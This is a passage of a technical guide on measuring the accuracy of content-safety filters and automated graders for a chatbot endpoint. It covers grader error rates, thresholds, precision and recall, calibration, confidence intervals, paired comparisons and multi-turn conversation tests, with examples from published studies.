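The correction can't fix this result. The grader's false-safe rate would be 20% on all 100 harmful responses, but it is 100% on those that reach the grader. With that rate and a false-unsafe rate of zero, the formula becomes zero divided by zero.

Shared training data causes a milder version of the problem. If a filter and a grader learned from the same labels, they may both miss the same coded insults. Suppose 20 harmful responses pass the filter and the grader misses 10 of them, although it missed only 10% of harmful responses in an earlier test without a filter. It flags 10, and correcting for the earlier miss rate gives about 11 instead of 20. The team therefore has to measure the false-safe rate on responses that have passed the filter, which are likely to be harder to grade.

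Sharing the policy text is different, because the filter and the grader are both supposed to apply the team's policy. But the benchmark can then miss gaps in the policy. If the policy doesn't mention disordered eating, the filter may pass a starvation plan, the grader may accept it, and the report will show no violation. Human reviewers with the same policy would also have to accept the plan, unless the team asks them to report harmful responses that the policy allows.

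Models from different developers can also make the same errors. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) tested four guard models alone on harmful requests and compared their results with a served model's refusals. For the 122 requests about violence and weapons, the four together were 1.84 times as likely to catch a request that the model refused as one that it answered. The ratio was 17 for Llama Guard 3 but only 1.07 for a guard model based on OpenAI's gpt-oss. The paper compares filters with a served model, not with graders, but it suggests that using a different vendor's model doesn't guarantee independent errors.

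It is not clear whether models are lenient when grading their own responses, and *ADVERSA* (2026) had too few conversations to settle the question. Using a grader only on other vendors' models is still a sensible precaution. *Single Canonical Prompts* did this with Claude, then had GPT-4o regrade 250 of the responses. The two graders agreed on 95% of verdicts about unsafe compliance, with a kappa of 0.67.

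MLCommons considered Llama Guard and WildGuard for the jury of models that grades responses in AILuminate, but it keeps the final membership confidential. This creates a small difficulty for operators who use Llama Guard as their filter, because they can't tell how much the grader overlaps with it.

### Microsoft's safety evaluators

Microsoft sells a grading service for testing customers' own applications. Its transparency note describes two copies of GPT-4o, one given extra training to send difficult prompts to the customer's endpoint and the other used to label the responses. The newer documentation mentions only "a set of language models". The service tests the whole endpoint and doesn't report separate results for the filter.

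For hate, violence and self-harm, Microsoft's evaluators take a prompt and a response and return a severity score from 0 to 7, a reason for the score, and a pass or fail. By default, a response fails if it scores 4 or above, where medium severity begins. The defect rate is the share of responses in the test set that fail. If 8 of 200 responses score 4 or above for violence, the violence defect rate is 4%.

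This is the observed rate in the correction formula, so it includes the grader's errors. Like AILuminate's score, it does not reflect unnecessary blocking.

A customer who runs GPT-4o behind Azure's filter could have GPT-4o writing the prompts, answering them and grading the answers. The filter's policy text also overlaps with the evaluators', as both grade positive descriptions of a social group as low-severity hate. They differ on violence. The filter's definitions rate neutral references to genocide as medium severity, while the evaluators' definitions rate real events described without graphic detail or glorification as low. The filter might therefore block a history lesson that the evaluators would pass, and because the lesson would never reach them, the defect rate would not record the mistake.

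Microsoft compared its automated labels with human labels on 500 English texts for each kind of harm. It reports a high rate of approximate matches for self-harm and a lower rate for violence and hate, but gives no figures. The loosest standard for a match allowed a difference of two severity levels. Under that standard, a text that people graded 5 and the automated evaluator graded 3 would count as a match, even though 5 is a fail and 3 is a pass. The people and the evaluator also had different guidelines, especially for hate.

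A customer therefore can't get the error rates for the correction from this comparison. Microsoft advises against relying on the evaluators alone, warns that they may label highly violent content "low" or "very low", and provides a column where reviewers can mark wrong verdicts. Microsoft's tests for hate cover some groups defined by gender, race or nationality, but none defined by religion, disability or sexuality.

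### How accurate graders are

The most detailed recent figures for hate come from *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* (Becker, Jongen and colleagues, 2026), which tested GPT-5-mini on 7,838 texts that language models had written about identity groups and that people had labelled. GPT-5-mini agreed with the human labels on 86.4% of the texts. It found 92% of the hateful texts, but also labelled 748 of about 4,200 non-hateful texts as hateful, a false-unsafe rate of roughly 18%. At that rate, an endpoint with almost no violations would appear to break the policy in nearly a fifth of its responses.

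The disagreement rate would be lower for most endpoints, because these texts were all about identity groups and many came from old, badly behaved models. The rate ranged from 6% for texts by GPT-3.5 to 29% for those by OPT, an early open model from Meta. In a newer sample, GPT-5-mini agreed with people on every text from two recent OpenAI models, which had refused most of the requests. Refusals are easy to grade, so a grader's accuracy on a model that often refuses is a poor guide to its accuracy on one that answers more requests.

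Graders seem to agree fairly well about open violence, though agreement doesn't prove they are right. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, had six models grade GPT-4o mini's responses to 56 prompts about violence, self-harm and crime. The graders agreed on whether an English response was safe 92% of the time, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.60. Alpha fell to 0.42 for the same responses in Telugu. The graders agreed 74% of the time on financial and other regulated advice, but this was no better than chance, since alpha was slightly below zero.

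Vishnubhotla and colleagues conclude that a jury of models isn't automatically more reliable than one model. AILuminate partly addresses this because several of its jurors were trained on the same human labels and should at least apply the same definition of a violation.

Self-harm has the most studies, nearly all of chatbots' responses in conversations. Three of them also measured how well clinicians agreed with each other:

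| Study | Measure | Clinicians with each other | Grader with clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| *VERA-MH Concept Paper* | Same rating | 36–48% | 41–60% |
| *VERA-MH* | Agreement corrected for chance | 0.77 | At least 0.77 |
| *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* | Correlation | 0.41 | 0.49 |

*VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025) and *VERA-MH* (2026) describe the same suicide-risk benchmark, which Bentley and colleagues validated with clinicians. Between the two papers, its developers narrowed the questions and arranged them as a flow chart, and agreement rose for both the clinicians and the grader. The clearer policy may have helped as much as a better model would have. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) covers mental health more broadly and concludes that its grader is at least as reliable as an independent clinician. Its figures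 support this conclusion, but matching a clinician is a low standard here because the clinicians agreed so little with one another.

High overall agreement can also hide weaker performance on the judgements that matter. For *SAFE-Teen* (2026), clinicians reviewed chatbots' conversations with simulated teenagers. Claude Sonnet 5.5 matched the clinicians' majority on 91% of 612 judgements and GPT-6.1 Sol on 89%, but most of those judgements were about whether a criterion applied. On the 58 judgements of how well the chatbot had responded, Sonnet's alpha was 0.66.

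The grader in *MHSafeEval* (2026) was too strict. It flagged at least 91% of the counselling replies that experts considered harmful, but it also flagged many that they accepted, which kept its kappa below 0.39. In a 2025 study listed in the review *Effectiveness of Chatbots in Mental Health Screening and Assessment*, three older models were too lenient, rating replies to suicidal people as more appropriate than expert suicidologists did.

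Guard models used as graders differ widely in how many harmful responses they catch. *Iris Content Guard* (2026) tested guard models alone on 74 harmful responses about self-harm, with each allowed a 5% false positive rate. The paper's own model caught 69 and the next best caught 38. Developers' tests of their own products deserve some caution, but a gap this large would greatly change an endpoint's measured violation rate.

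Accuracy also falls when people try to defeat a model's safeguards. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a grader flagged 6,642 responses in tests of such attempts, but people found only 1,437 of those responses harmful.

### Checking a sample by hand

Accuracy varies so much with the model, the language and the kind of harm that a team needs to measure its own error rates by having people review a sample of the graded responses without seeing the grader's verdicts. The sample must include responses that the grader passed, because any violations it missed will be among them.

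Human review is most useful for the responses the automated grader is least certain about. In *Who Judges the Judges?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) had three models grade each response for a Chinese safety benchmark. Experts then checked 20% of the responses on which all three models agreed, 40% of those with a two-to-one split, and 80% of those on which all three differed. When experts checked a response, their label replaced the models'. A team estimating a violation rate from such a sample has to weight the results, because each checked response represents five responses in the first group but only 1.25 in the last.

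Suppose the grader flags 147 (4%) of the 3,672 responses in a run on the example endpoint. People read all 147 and find 37 violations. They also read a random 300 of the 3,525 responses that passed and find one violation. Each of these 300 represents about 12 responses, so the team estimates that the grader missed about 12 violations and that the run contains about 49 in total, or 1.3%. Reading 447 responses takes about 15 hours, compared with 122 hours for the whole run.

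This estimate doesn't depend on error rates from an earlier version, so a change in the model's style can't distort it. It is still rough, because it would have been 1.0% if the 300 had contained no violations and 1.6% if they had contained two.

When the vendor updates the model behind the grader, the team can regrade the labelled responses from the earlier run and see which verdicts change. The responses and their human labels are fixed, so any difference comes from the grader.

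## Error rates, thresholds and sample sizes

The example endpoint's filter blocks 95% of harmful items and 3% of acceptable ones, measured at one threshold on only 400 items. The team also needs to know how the filter would perform at another threshold, on live traffic, or on a different 400 items.

### Moving the threshold

Suppose that the filter gives each item a score between 0 and 1 and blocks at 0.5 or above. If the harness has logged the scores, the team can recount the errors at other thresholds without running the test again:

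| Threshold | Harmful items blocked (of 200) | Acceptable items blocked (of 200) | Recall | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 198 | 30 | 99% | 15% | 86.8% |
| 0.5 | 190 | 6 | 95% | 3% | 96.9% |
| 0.7 | 170 | 2 | 85% | 1% | 98.8% |
| 0.9 | 120 | 0 | 60% | 0% | 100% |

Lowering the threshold never unblocks an item, so recall and the false positive rate can only rise or stay the same. The team has to trade higher recall against a lower false positive rate because the scores of harmful and acceptable items overlap. If a veiled threat scores 0.40 and a first-aid question scores 0.45, any threshold low enough to block the threat also blocks the question.

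If the team picks the threshold that scores best on the benchmark and reports that score, it will overstate the filter's performance, because some of the threshold's advantage is luck. The team can avoid this by choosing the threshold on one half of the items and reporting results on the other half.

Raising a filter's recall can greatly increase its false positives. Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, tested 14 guard models alone on 79,331 texts. One of them, Qwen Guard, can answer "safe", "unsafe" or "controversial", so testers have to decide whether "controversial" counts as a block. Counting it as a block raises Qwen Guard's recall from 47% to 84% but lowers its precision from 89% to 69%. Given the numbers of safe and unsafe texts, the false positive rate must have risen from about 7% to 46%. The "controversial" label was almost no help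 in identifying unsafe texts, since about 53% of the texts that received it were unsafe according to the benchmark's labels, compared with 55% of all the texts.

A fixed threshold can also stop working when the model behind it changes. If an update raises every score by 0.1, the items stay in the same order, but a threshold of 0.5 now blocks everything that used to score 0.4 or more. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) studies filters that keep their old threshold after such an update. It counts a filter as damaged if its false positive rate at least doubles or falls by at least half. A large fall often means that the filter is blocking less of everything, including harmful text, so it isn't necessarily an improvement.

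### Harmful posts that narrowly miss a threshold

Bluesky, the source of ModerationBench's posts, publishes its moderation labels and in 2024 released the code that applies some of them automatically. The code handles images and doesn't involve a language-model endpoint, but it offers a rare view of fixed thresholds in use. A commercial classifier from Hive scores each image on 128 visual classes, and Bluesky's code compares only 16 of these scores with fixed thresholds. For example, an image gets the self-harm label if its self-harm score is at least 0.96.

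Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, looked for harmful posts that this system had missed. They took 336 posts with automatic labels and found the most similar unlabelled post for each. They ran the unlabelled posts through Hive's classifier and applied the published rules, which flagged 47. Two annotators examined the other 289 and judged 36 harmful.

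On 22 of these 36 posts, at least one score that the rules use was between 0.55 and its threshold. The near misses on self-harm fell short by a median of 0.21. The other 14 posts had no score close to a threshold, but they scored at least 0.80 on classes for which Bluesky has no rule, mostly classes for sexually suggestive images. A lower threshold could catch posts in the first group, but catching the second group requires new rules. If a harness logs only the final verdict, its users can't tell these two kinds of miss apart.

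Singh and colleagues suggest that the fixed thresholds may be arbitrary, but lower ones may not be better. Lower thresholds would also flag harmless posts with scores in the same range, and the annotators had accepted 253 of the 289 posts. A team would need the scores of both groups to choose a good threshold. Bluesky may also have changed its rules since 2024, although the published code still flagged 311 of the 336 labelled posts.

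### F1, the precision-recall curve and calibration

F1, the combination of precision and recall introduced earlier, can also be written in terms of counts:

F1 = 2 × correct blocks / (2 × correct blocks + wrong blocks + misses)

The example endpoint's F1 is 380 / (380 + 6 + 10), or 0.96. The formula gives misses and wrong blocks equal weight and leaves out acceptable items that the filter lets through. A filter that blocks too much can therefore still have a high F1. On the benchmark by Harsh and colleagues, a filter that blocked every text would have an F1 of 0.71, higher than 8 of the 14 guard models.

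To calculate the area under the precision-recall curve, a program sorts the items by score and lowers the threshold past one item at a time. A common method records the precision each time the threshold passes a harmful item, then averages these values. Suppose five items, from highest score to lowest, are harmful, harmful, acceptable, harmful and acceptable. Precision at the three harmful items is 1/1, 2/2 and 3/4, so the area is about 0.92. Random scores would give an area close to the share of harmful items, so an area of 0.6 is poor when half the items are harmful but impressive when only 1% are.

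The area under the curve depends only on the order of the scores. If an update raises every score by 0.1, the area stays the same while the error rates at a fixed threshold change, so a team that tracks only the area will miss the change.

A filter is well calibrated if its scores can be read as probabilities, so that about 90% of the items it scores near 0.9 are harmful. To compute expected calibration error, the usual measure, evaluators group items by score, find the gap between each group's average score and its share of harmful items, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. If 70 of 100 items scored near 0.9 are harmful, that group's gap is about 0.2.

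Guard models have tended to be overconfident. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) found average calibration errors above 10% even for better models such as WildGuard. Models that rank content well can still be overconfident. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), Qwen3Guard had a high area under the curve but made many wrong predictions with more than 90% confidence. Such errors matter most when a team sends only uncertain cases to human reviewers, because the reviewers never see the confident mistakes.

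The metrics available depend on what the endpoint returns:

| Returned for each item | What a team can calculate |
|---|---|
| Blocked or not blocked | Recall, false positive rate, precision and F1 at the current threshold |
| A severity level | The same four at each level |
| A score from 0 to 1 | The same four at any threshold, the area under the curve, and calibration |

If an endpoint returns only a verdict but lets customers change the threshold, they can repeat the test at each setting to get a few points on the curve.

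Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared 19 filters in *POLY-GUARD* but did not report the area under the curve, partly because services such as Azure's and Amazon's don't give a confidence score. They also pointed out that nobody has shown the probabilities behind guard models' verdicts to be calibrated. That is a good reason not to treat these scores as literal probabilities, but the area under the curve depends only on how they rank the examples.

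### When harmful requests are rare

Precision, the share of the filter's blocks that were correct, was 96.9% on the balanced test. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 live requests is harmful and that the filter's recall and false positive rate stay the same. A million requests then include 1,000 harmful ones, of which the filter blocks 950, and 999,000 acceptable ones, of which it blocks 29,970. Precision falls to 950 / 30,920, or 3.1%.

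| Share of requests that are harmful | Correct blocks per million | Wrong blocks per million | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 475,000 | 15,000 | 96.9% |
| 10% | 95,000 | 27,000 | 77.9% |
| 1% | 9,500 | 29,700 | 24.2% |
| 0.1% | 950 | 29,970 | 3.1% |

The filter is equally good in every row. F1 falls along with precision, from 0.96 in the first row to 0.06 in the last.

The meaning of a score also depends on how common harmful requests are. If a score of 0.9 is well calibrated on a balanced test, items with that score are nine times as likely to be harmful as acceptable. In traffic with 999 acceptable requests for every harmful one, the odds fall to 9 to 999, so fewer than 1% of requests with that score are harmful.

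Harsh and colleagues produced a similar effect with real text. They had labelled most of their texts by another classifier's toxicity score, counting anything above 0.5 as unsafe, and then tried other cut-offs. Raising the cut-off from 0.3 to 0.7 reduced the unsafe share of the benchmark from 91% to 24%. Qwen Guard's precision fell from 97% to 34%, although its answers did not change. Its recall rose from 71% to 92%, probably because the texts still labelled unsafe were the most obvious ones.

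The example endpoint's 3.1% precision is probably too pessimistic, because its false positive rate was measured on benign look-alikes. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) reports that its guard model wrongly flagged 4.8% of the safe look-alikes in XSTest (12 of 250), and the model presumably flags far fewer everyday questions. If the example endpoint's filter blocks only 0.1% of ordinary requests, it makes 999 wrong blocks per million, and precision rises to 49%. The team therefore needs to measure false positives on a random sample of live traffic as well as on look-alikes.

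An endpoint's operator also needs to know how rare harmful requests are. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem at Pinterest, where the aim was to measure what fraction of views went to violating content each day, although violations are often rare and human labels are expensive. The rate among random Bluesky posts, 27 in 1,000, may be very different from the share on a tutoring or coding endpoint.

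A filter with low precision can still be useful. Scientific American's *The paradoxical math of false alarms* points out that most fire alarms are false, but a false one does little harm and a real one can save lives. It also cites Bruce Schneier's rough estimate that mass surveillance would produce tens of millions of false alarms for every real terrorist plot it uncovered. Whether a content filter is more like the fire alarm depends on what people lose when it wrongly blocks them.

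### Should recall decide?

Harsh and colleagues rank their 14 guard models by recall and argue that safety-critical applications should do the same. Their argument is roughly as follows:

1. A missed harmful item poses a greater risk than a wrongly blocked safe one.
2. Some models with high precision miss up to 75% of unsafe text, which is unacceptable however precise they are.
3. Recall should therefore be the main basis for choosing a filter.

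The premises are plausible, but they don't support ranking by recall alone. A filter that blocked everything would have a recall of 100% and come first. Qwen Guard ranks first with a recall of 84%, but it also blocks 46% of the safe texts.

The first premise is about one miss and one wrong block, but lowering a threshold rarely trades them one for one. On the benchmark, counting "controversial" as a block catches about 16,200 more unsafe texts and wrongly blocks about 14,100 more safe ones. That is worthwhile if a miss is worse than a wrong block, and Harsh and colleagues conclude that the extra recall outweighs the false positives. But if 1 in 1,000 requests is harmful and the error rates stay the same, each additional catch comes with about 1,050 wrong blocks. The stricter setting is worth using only if a miss is at least 1,050 times as bad as a wrong block. Many people would accept that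 for suicide instructions, but few would for insults, which is a good reason to set a separate threshold for each category.

Wrong blocks can also be dangerous, as when a filter stops a message from someone in distress. If customers turn the filter off because of too many wrong blocks, its recall drops to zero.

In defence of the ranking, Qwen Guard's 46% false positive rate may greatly overstate how often it would block ordinary requests. All the safe texts come from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection for research on toxic language. Some are probably mildly abusive, and since a classifier labelled them, some of Qwen Guard's flags may be correct. But a benchmark using these texts can't show that the false positive rate is acceptable either.

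Kang and colleagues report recall, the false positive rate and F1, because a filter that flags too aggressively can have excellent recall. They worry more about the opposite fault. On social-media items, the filters' average precision was 70% and their average recall only 48%, which Kang and colleagues call a "conservative bias" towards letting harmful text through. (Harsh and colleagues use "conservative" in the same way, although many readers would expect a conservative filter to block more.)

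Precision is higher than recall whenever a filter has more misses than wrong blocks. That comparison depends on the mix of harmful and harmless items, so it is a poor guide to how a filter will behave in live traffic. On its balanced test, the example endpoint's filter had 10 misses and 6 wrong blocks. At the same threshold, it would have 50 misses and 29,970 wrong blocks in a million live requests.

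The recall argument's second premise is its most useful part and works as a minimum standard. A team can reject any filter whose recall is too low for a given kind of harm, then compare the rest by their false positive rates.

### What 200 items can show

Each subcategory in the example endpoint's core set has 200 harmful items. If the filter blocks all 200, its measured recall is 100%, but it could still miss harmful items outside the test. A filter with a true miss rate of 1.5% has a 0.985²⁰⁰, or about 5%, chance of blocking all 200, so the team can't rule out a miss rate of up to about 1.5%. Dividing 3 by the number of items gives a quick approximation of this limit.

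If the filter misses 10 of the 200, the team can calculate a 95% confidence interval for recall. The method should produce intervals that contain the true value in about 95% of repeated samples. The textbook formula is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the measured recall and n the number of items. It gives 92.0% to 98.0%. But with no misses it gives 100% to 100%, as if 200 items could prove that a filter was perfect.

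Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, argue against this formula for tests with fewer than a few hundred items. In their simulations with 100 items, its "95%" intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which, with z = 1.96, is

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

If a filter blocks 190 of 200 harmful items, its measured recall is 95%, with a 95% Wilson interval of 91.0% to 97.3%. The interval extends further below 95% than above it because recall cannot exceed 100%.

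The bootstrap, another popular method, draws repeated samples from the test results. It has the same weakness, because resampling 200 correct blocks will never produce a miss. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) compared methods on simulated pass-or-fail tests with between 15 and 100 items. Overall, "95%" bootstrap intervals contained the true value 83% of the time, while Wilson intervals contained it 95% of the time. In the worst setting, the figures were 17% and 91%.

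False positive rates need intervals too. For 6 wrong blocks out of 200, the Wilson interval is 1.4% to 6.4%, or about 14,000 to 64,000 wrong blocks per million requests. The uncertainty is larger when a study finds few harmful items. Singh and colleagues found that Bluesky's moderation service had labelled only 6 of the 27 harmful posts in the random sample, a recall of 22% with a Wilson interval of 11% to 41%.

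F1 requires a different calculation because it isn't a simple average over items. Bowyer and colleagues add 1 to each of the four counts (correct blocks, wrong blocks, misses and correct passes) and use the results to draw 2,000 plausible sets of true proportions. They calculate F1 for each set and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the F1 values.

All these intervals treat the items as independent random draws from the harmful text that the filter will face. A set of 200 items with many rewordings contains less information than 200 independent items. Suppose the set consists of 40 ideas, each in five versions, and the correlation between results for versions of the same idea is 0.5. The standard correction, called the design effect, is 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.5 = 3, so the 200 items provide about as much information as 67 independent ones. The interval for a recall of 95% widens to about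 87% to 98%. None of these intervals account for wrong labels or for types of harm that the team did not think to include.

### Comparing two versions

Suppose that the operator updates the filter and wants to know whether recall has fallen from 95% to 90%. Power is the chance that a test will detect a real change of a given size, and 80% is a common target. If the team treats the two runs as independent samples, the number of items it needs for each version is

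n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level and 0.84 to 80% power. With recalls of 0.95 and 0.90, the answer is about 430. With only 200 items for each version, power is about 48%, so the team would miss a doubling of the miss rate slightly more than half the time.

It can do better by running both versions on the same items and looking at those on which they differ. An example for one subcategory:

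| | New version blocks | New version lets through |
|---|---|---|
| Old version blocks | 182 | 8 |
| Old version lets through | 2 | 8 |

Recall has fallen from 95% to 92%. McNemar's test ignores the 190 items on which the versions agree and uses the other 10, of which 8 are newly missed and 2 are newly caught. If the versions were equally good, each of these 10 would be equally likely to fall in either group. The chance of a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would then be 112 / 1,024, so p is about 0.11. This is weak evidence of a decline, but it is not evidence that the versions are equally good.

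A single item can change the conclusion. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) uses the same test to compare two methods on 20 problems and finds 8 changes in one direction and 1 in the other, which gives a p-value of about 0.04. The team would therefore be unwise to treat 0.05 as a sharp boundary between harmless and harmful updates. It can also read the 8 newly missed items in a few minutes. If all 8 are in Thai, or all encourage disordered eating, the team learns more from that pattern than from the p-value.

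Pairing reduces the number of items needed. If the new version newly misses 6% of items and newly catches 1%, the team needs about 210 items instead of 430 to detect the five-point fall with 80% power. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, found a similar reduction across 40 comparisons of language models on public benchmarks, where the unpaired method needed a median of 2.15 times as many items as the paired method.

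Kotawala also warns against taking the number that a standard sample-size calculator gives for each of two independent samples and multiplying it by a correction for pairing. With several popular tools, this gives only about half the number of items needed. In one example, it gave 515 when the right answer was 1,028.

Small changes are hard to detect even with large benchmarks. Two models differed by 0.46 percentage points on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning with 10,042 questions. An approximate version of McNemar's test gave a p-value of 0.049 and the exact version gave 0.054, on either side of the usual 0.05 threshold. Two hundred items are too few to reliably detect a change of one or two points in a filter's recall.

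### Testing 18 subcategories at once

The example endpoint's team has to make this comparison for all 18 subcategories. If nothing has changed, the tests are independent and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁸, or about 60%. A team that investigates every p-value below 0.05 will therefore often investigate differences that are due to chance.

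The exact test is somewhat stricter than its nominal level. With 10 changed items, only a 9-to-1 or 10-to-0 split gives a p-value below 0.05, and this happens by chance about 2% of the time. If every subcategory had 10 changed items, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 32%.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, which lowers the cut-off for each to 0.0028. A subcategory with no newly caught items then needs at least 10 newly missed ones to count as worse. Holm's method gives the same protection but is slightly less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 / 18, the next with 0.05 / 17, and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its cut-off. The Benjamini–Hochberg method instead limits the expected share of false alarms among the subcategories it flags.

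These corrections make it easier to miss a real decline. With Bonferroni, the team would need about 400 items in each subcategory, instead of 210, to keep 80% power to detect the five-point fall. For a safety test, it may be better to accept some false alarms at first and retest any subcategory that looks worse with new items, since retesting takes a little time and a missed decline could affect users for months.

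Testing after every small change adds to the problem, because even an unchanged filter will eventually produce a low p-value. Some statistical tests remain valid however often someone checks the results, but they need more data. In Kotawala's analysis of a public leaderboard, they roughly doubled the number of items required.

### What an average conceals

Pooling all 18 subcategories could hide a failure in one of them, although it would avoid multiple tests and give a much narrower interval. If the filter blocks 196 of 200 harmful items in each of 17 subcategories, but only 88 of 200 in the last, suicide instructions, it has blocked 3,420 of 3,600 items. Overall recall is then exactly 95%, with an interval of 94.2% to 95.7%, even though more than half of the suicide instructions got through.

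The average is also a poor way to detect a decline in a single category. If recall for suicide instructions had been 98% in the previous version, the fall to 44% would have lowered the average by only three points.

Uneven test sets can hide a filter's failures in small categories. Only 173 of the 43,393 unsafe texts used by Harsh and colleagues concern suicide or self-harm. A filter that missed all of them could still have an overall recall of 99.6%. Bowyer and colleagues recommend analysing the parts of a benchmark separately, because a large total doesn't make up for small numbers in each part.

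Reporting the lowest subcategory alongside the average would expose the failure in suicide instructions, but the lowest figure can also be low by chance. If true recall were 95% in all 18 subcategories and each were tested on 200 items, the worst result would typically be around 92%. A result of 92% in one subcategory is therefore a reason to test more items, while 44% is far too low to be due to chance.

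## Testing whole conversations

A recall of 95% describes how a filter handles separate test items, but people in distress seldom put everything that matters into one message. Before a team can count errors, it has to decide whether each item is a single message, a prompt with its response, or a whole conversation.

### What a single message leaves out

Suppose someone using the example endpoint asks how to find a good home for a cat. They then ask for help with a letter thanking an old teacher, and ask how to close an email account so that their family won't have to. Finally, they write that it's a relief to have everything arranged and that they won't need plans for the summer. Each message is acceptable under the policy, and the filter should let it through. But together the messages read like a goodbye, and a good response would ask how the person is and whether they are thinking about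 suicide.

A filter that receives one message at a time can't detect this growing risk at any threshold. If a second user sends the same four messages after mentioning a new job in Canada, the filter gives those four the same scores for both users, so it blocks both users or neither.

A filter that receives the whole conversation has the information to tell the two users apart, but it may not use it well. Guard models became more lenient when testers attached harmless Wikipedia articles to a query, and an hour of harmless chat might have the same effect.

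Another approach is to collect warning signs as they appear. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a safeguard called "safety context", which combines safety signals from across a user's conversations. OpenAI tested the model with and without safety context on conversations about self-harm and violence in which typically no single message reveals what the user intends. It reports significant gains with safety context on every set of conversations. Those gains reflect the model and the safeguard together, so they need to be reported separately from the results for the model alone.

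To test a filter by itself on a conversation, the harness can submit the first message, then the first two, and so on, and record where the filter first blocks. Annotators mark the earliest message at which the risk is clear enough to act on. If they mark the fourth message and the filter first blocks at the ninth, a simple count of catches includes the conversation, even though messages four through eight got through.

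### Replayed, scripted and simulated conversations

Testing a model on conversations is harder, because its replies affect what the user writes next. The most direct method is to replay a stored conversation from production up to a certain point and grade the model's next response. The user's words are real, and every version gets the same input. But an older model wrote the earlier replies, so the new one has to continue a conversation it might have handled differently from the start. Privacy is also a serious concern, since these are some of the most personal things people type. The operator needs permission to use them and has to remove identifying details, some of which may matter for judging the risk.

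Scripted turns avoid the privacy problem. Writers fix the user's messages in advance, and the model answers each in turn. Every run uses the same messages, whatever the model replies. If a reply includes the question "Are you safe?" and the next scripted message is about an email account, the model may seem to be failing to get through to the user, when no reply could have changed that message. This will happen more often in longer scripts.

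A simulated user is a language model that plays a person from a written description and responds to whatever the tested model writes. Transluce, a research organisation, published the largest independent test of this kind in August 2026, covering 157 simulated users and 77 model variants from eight developers. It generated more than 50,000 conversations, about four for each pairing of user and variant, averaging about 20 messages each. Automated judges graded 14 behaviours, which Transluce had defined with more than 30 clinical experts.

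Simulated conversations differ from run to run, so a team has to repeat them and compare averages. Repeating a conversation adds less information than simulating a new one, just as rewording a test item adds less than writing a new one. Each variant in the Transluce test had roughly 650 conversations, but they all used the same 157 invented people.

Simulation doesn't fully solve the privacy problem either, because somebody has to look at real conversations to check whether the simulated ones are realistic. Transluce used anonymised information from OpenAI and Anthropic on how people talk to ChatGPT and Claude about mental health. *K-Bench* (2026), in which risk can emerge over up to 20 turns, compared its synthetic patients directly with real conversations between people and AI systems. Its developers believe it is the first mental health benchmark to do so.

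### OpenAI's production benchmarks

The production benchmarks that replaced OpenAI's standard tests use fixed conversations. OpenAI built them around cases where its existing models did not yet respond ideally. A grader checks each response against OpenAI's policies, and the score, "not_unsafe", is the share of responses that pass.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares two versions of GPT-5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model. The second followed work with more than 170 mental health experts. These are some of the results:

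| Category | August 15, 2025 | October 3, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Self-harm/intent | 0.874 | 0.933 |
| Self-harm/instructions | 0.805 | 0.890 |
| Mental health | 0.273* | 0.926 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.507* | 0.976 |
| Non-violent hate | 0.800 | 0.853 |
| Hate/threatening | 0.780 | 0.791 |
| Extremism | 0.933 | 0.925 |

The asterisks mark two test sets created after the August version launched, so OpenAI tested that version on them later. "Mental health" here covers signs of delusions, psychosis or mania, and "emotional reliance" covers unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT.

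All these scores measure GPT-5's responses; no separate filter was tested. They are easy to misread because some labels, such as "self-harm/intent", are also categories in OpenAI's moderation service. The 0.933 for self-harm intent is the share of GPT-5's responses that graders accepted, not the share of such messages that a filter would catch.

Because OpenAI chose difficult conversations, a 7% failure rate on this set is also compatible with a far lower one in average traffic.

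The jump from 0.273 to 0.926 needs the most careful interpretation. Failures on that set fell by 90%, while OpenAI puts the overall reduction in responses that fell short of its desired behaviour at 65% to 80%. A test built from a model's known failures tends to overstate the next model's improvement. Suppose a model fails 10% of conversations at random, and a team collects 100 that it failed. The same model will pass about 90 of them on a second run without having improved.

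That kind of luck can't explain much of OpenAI's result, because the August version still failed 73% of the set when OpenAI tested it retrospectively. Its failures were evidently persistent, and the October version fixed most of them. But the set can't show much about whether the October version fails in conversations that the August version handled well.

The small fall in extremism is probably noise. The addendum doesn't give sample sizes, but 112 acceptable responses out of 120, followed by 111 out of 120, would produce these two scores. Some of OpenAI's later test sets may be even smaller. Its August 2026 table gives six models extremism scores of 0.906, 0.925 or 0.943, which match 48, 49 and 50 acceptable responses out of 53. A larger set could give the same figures, but when the size is unknown, a difference of two points is weak evidence of a real change.

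### When fixed and simulated tests disagree

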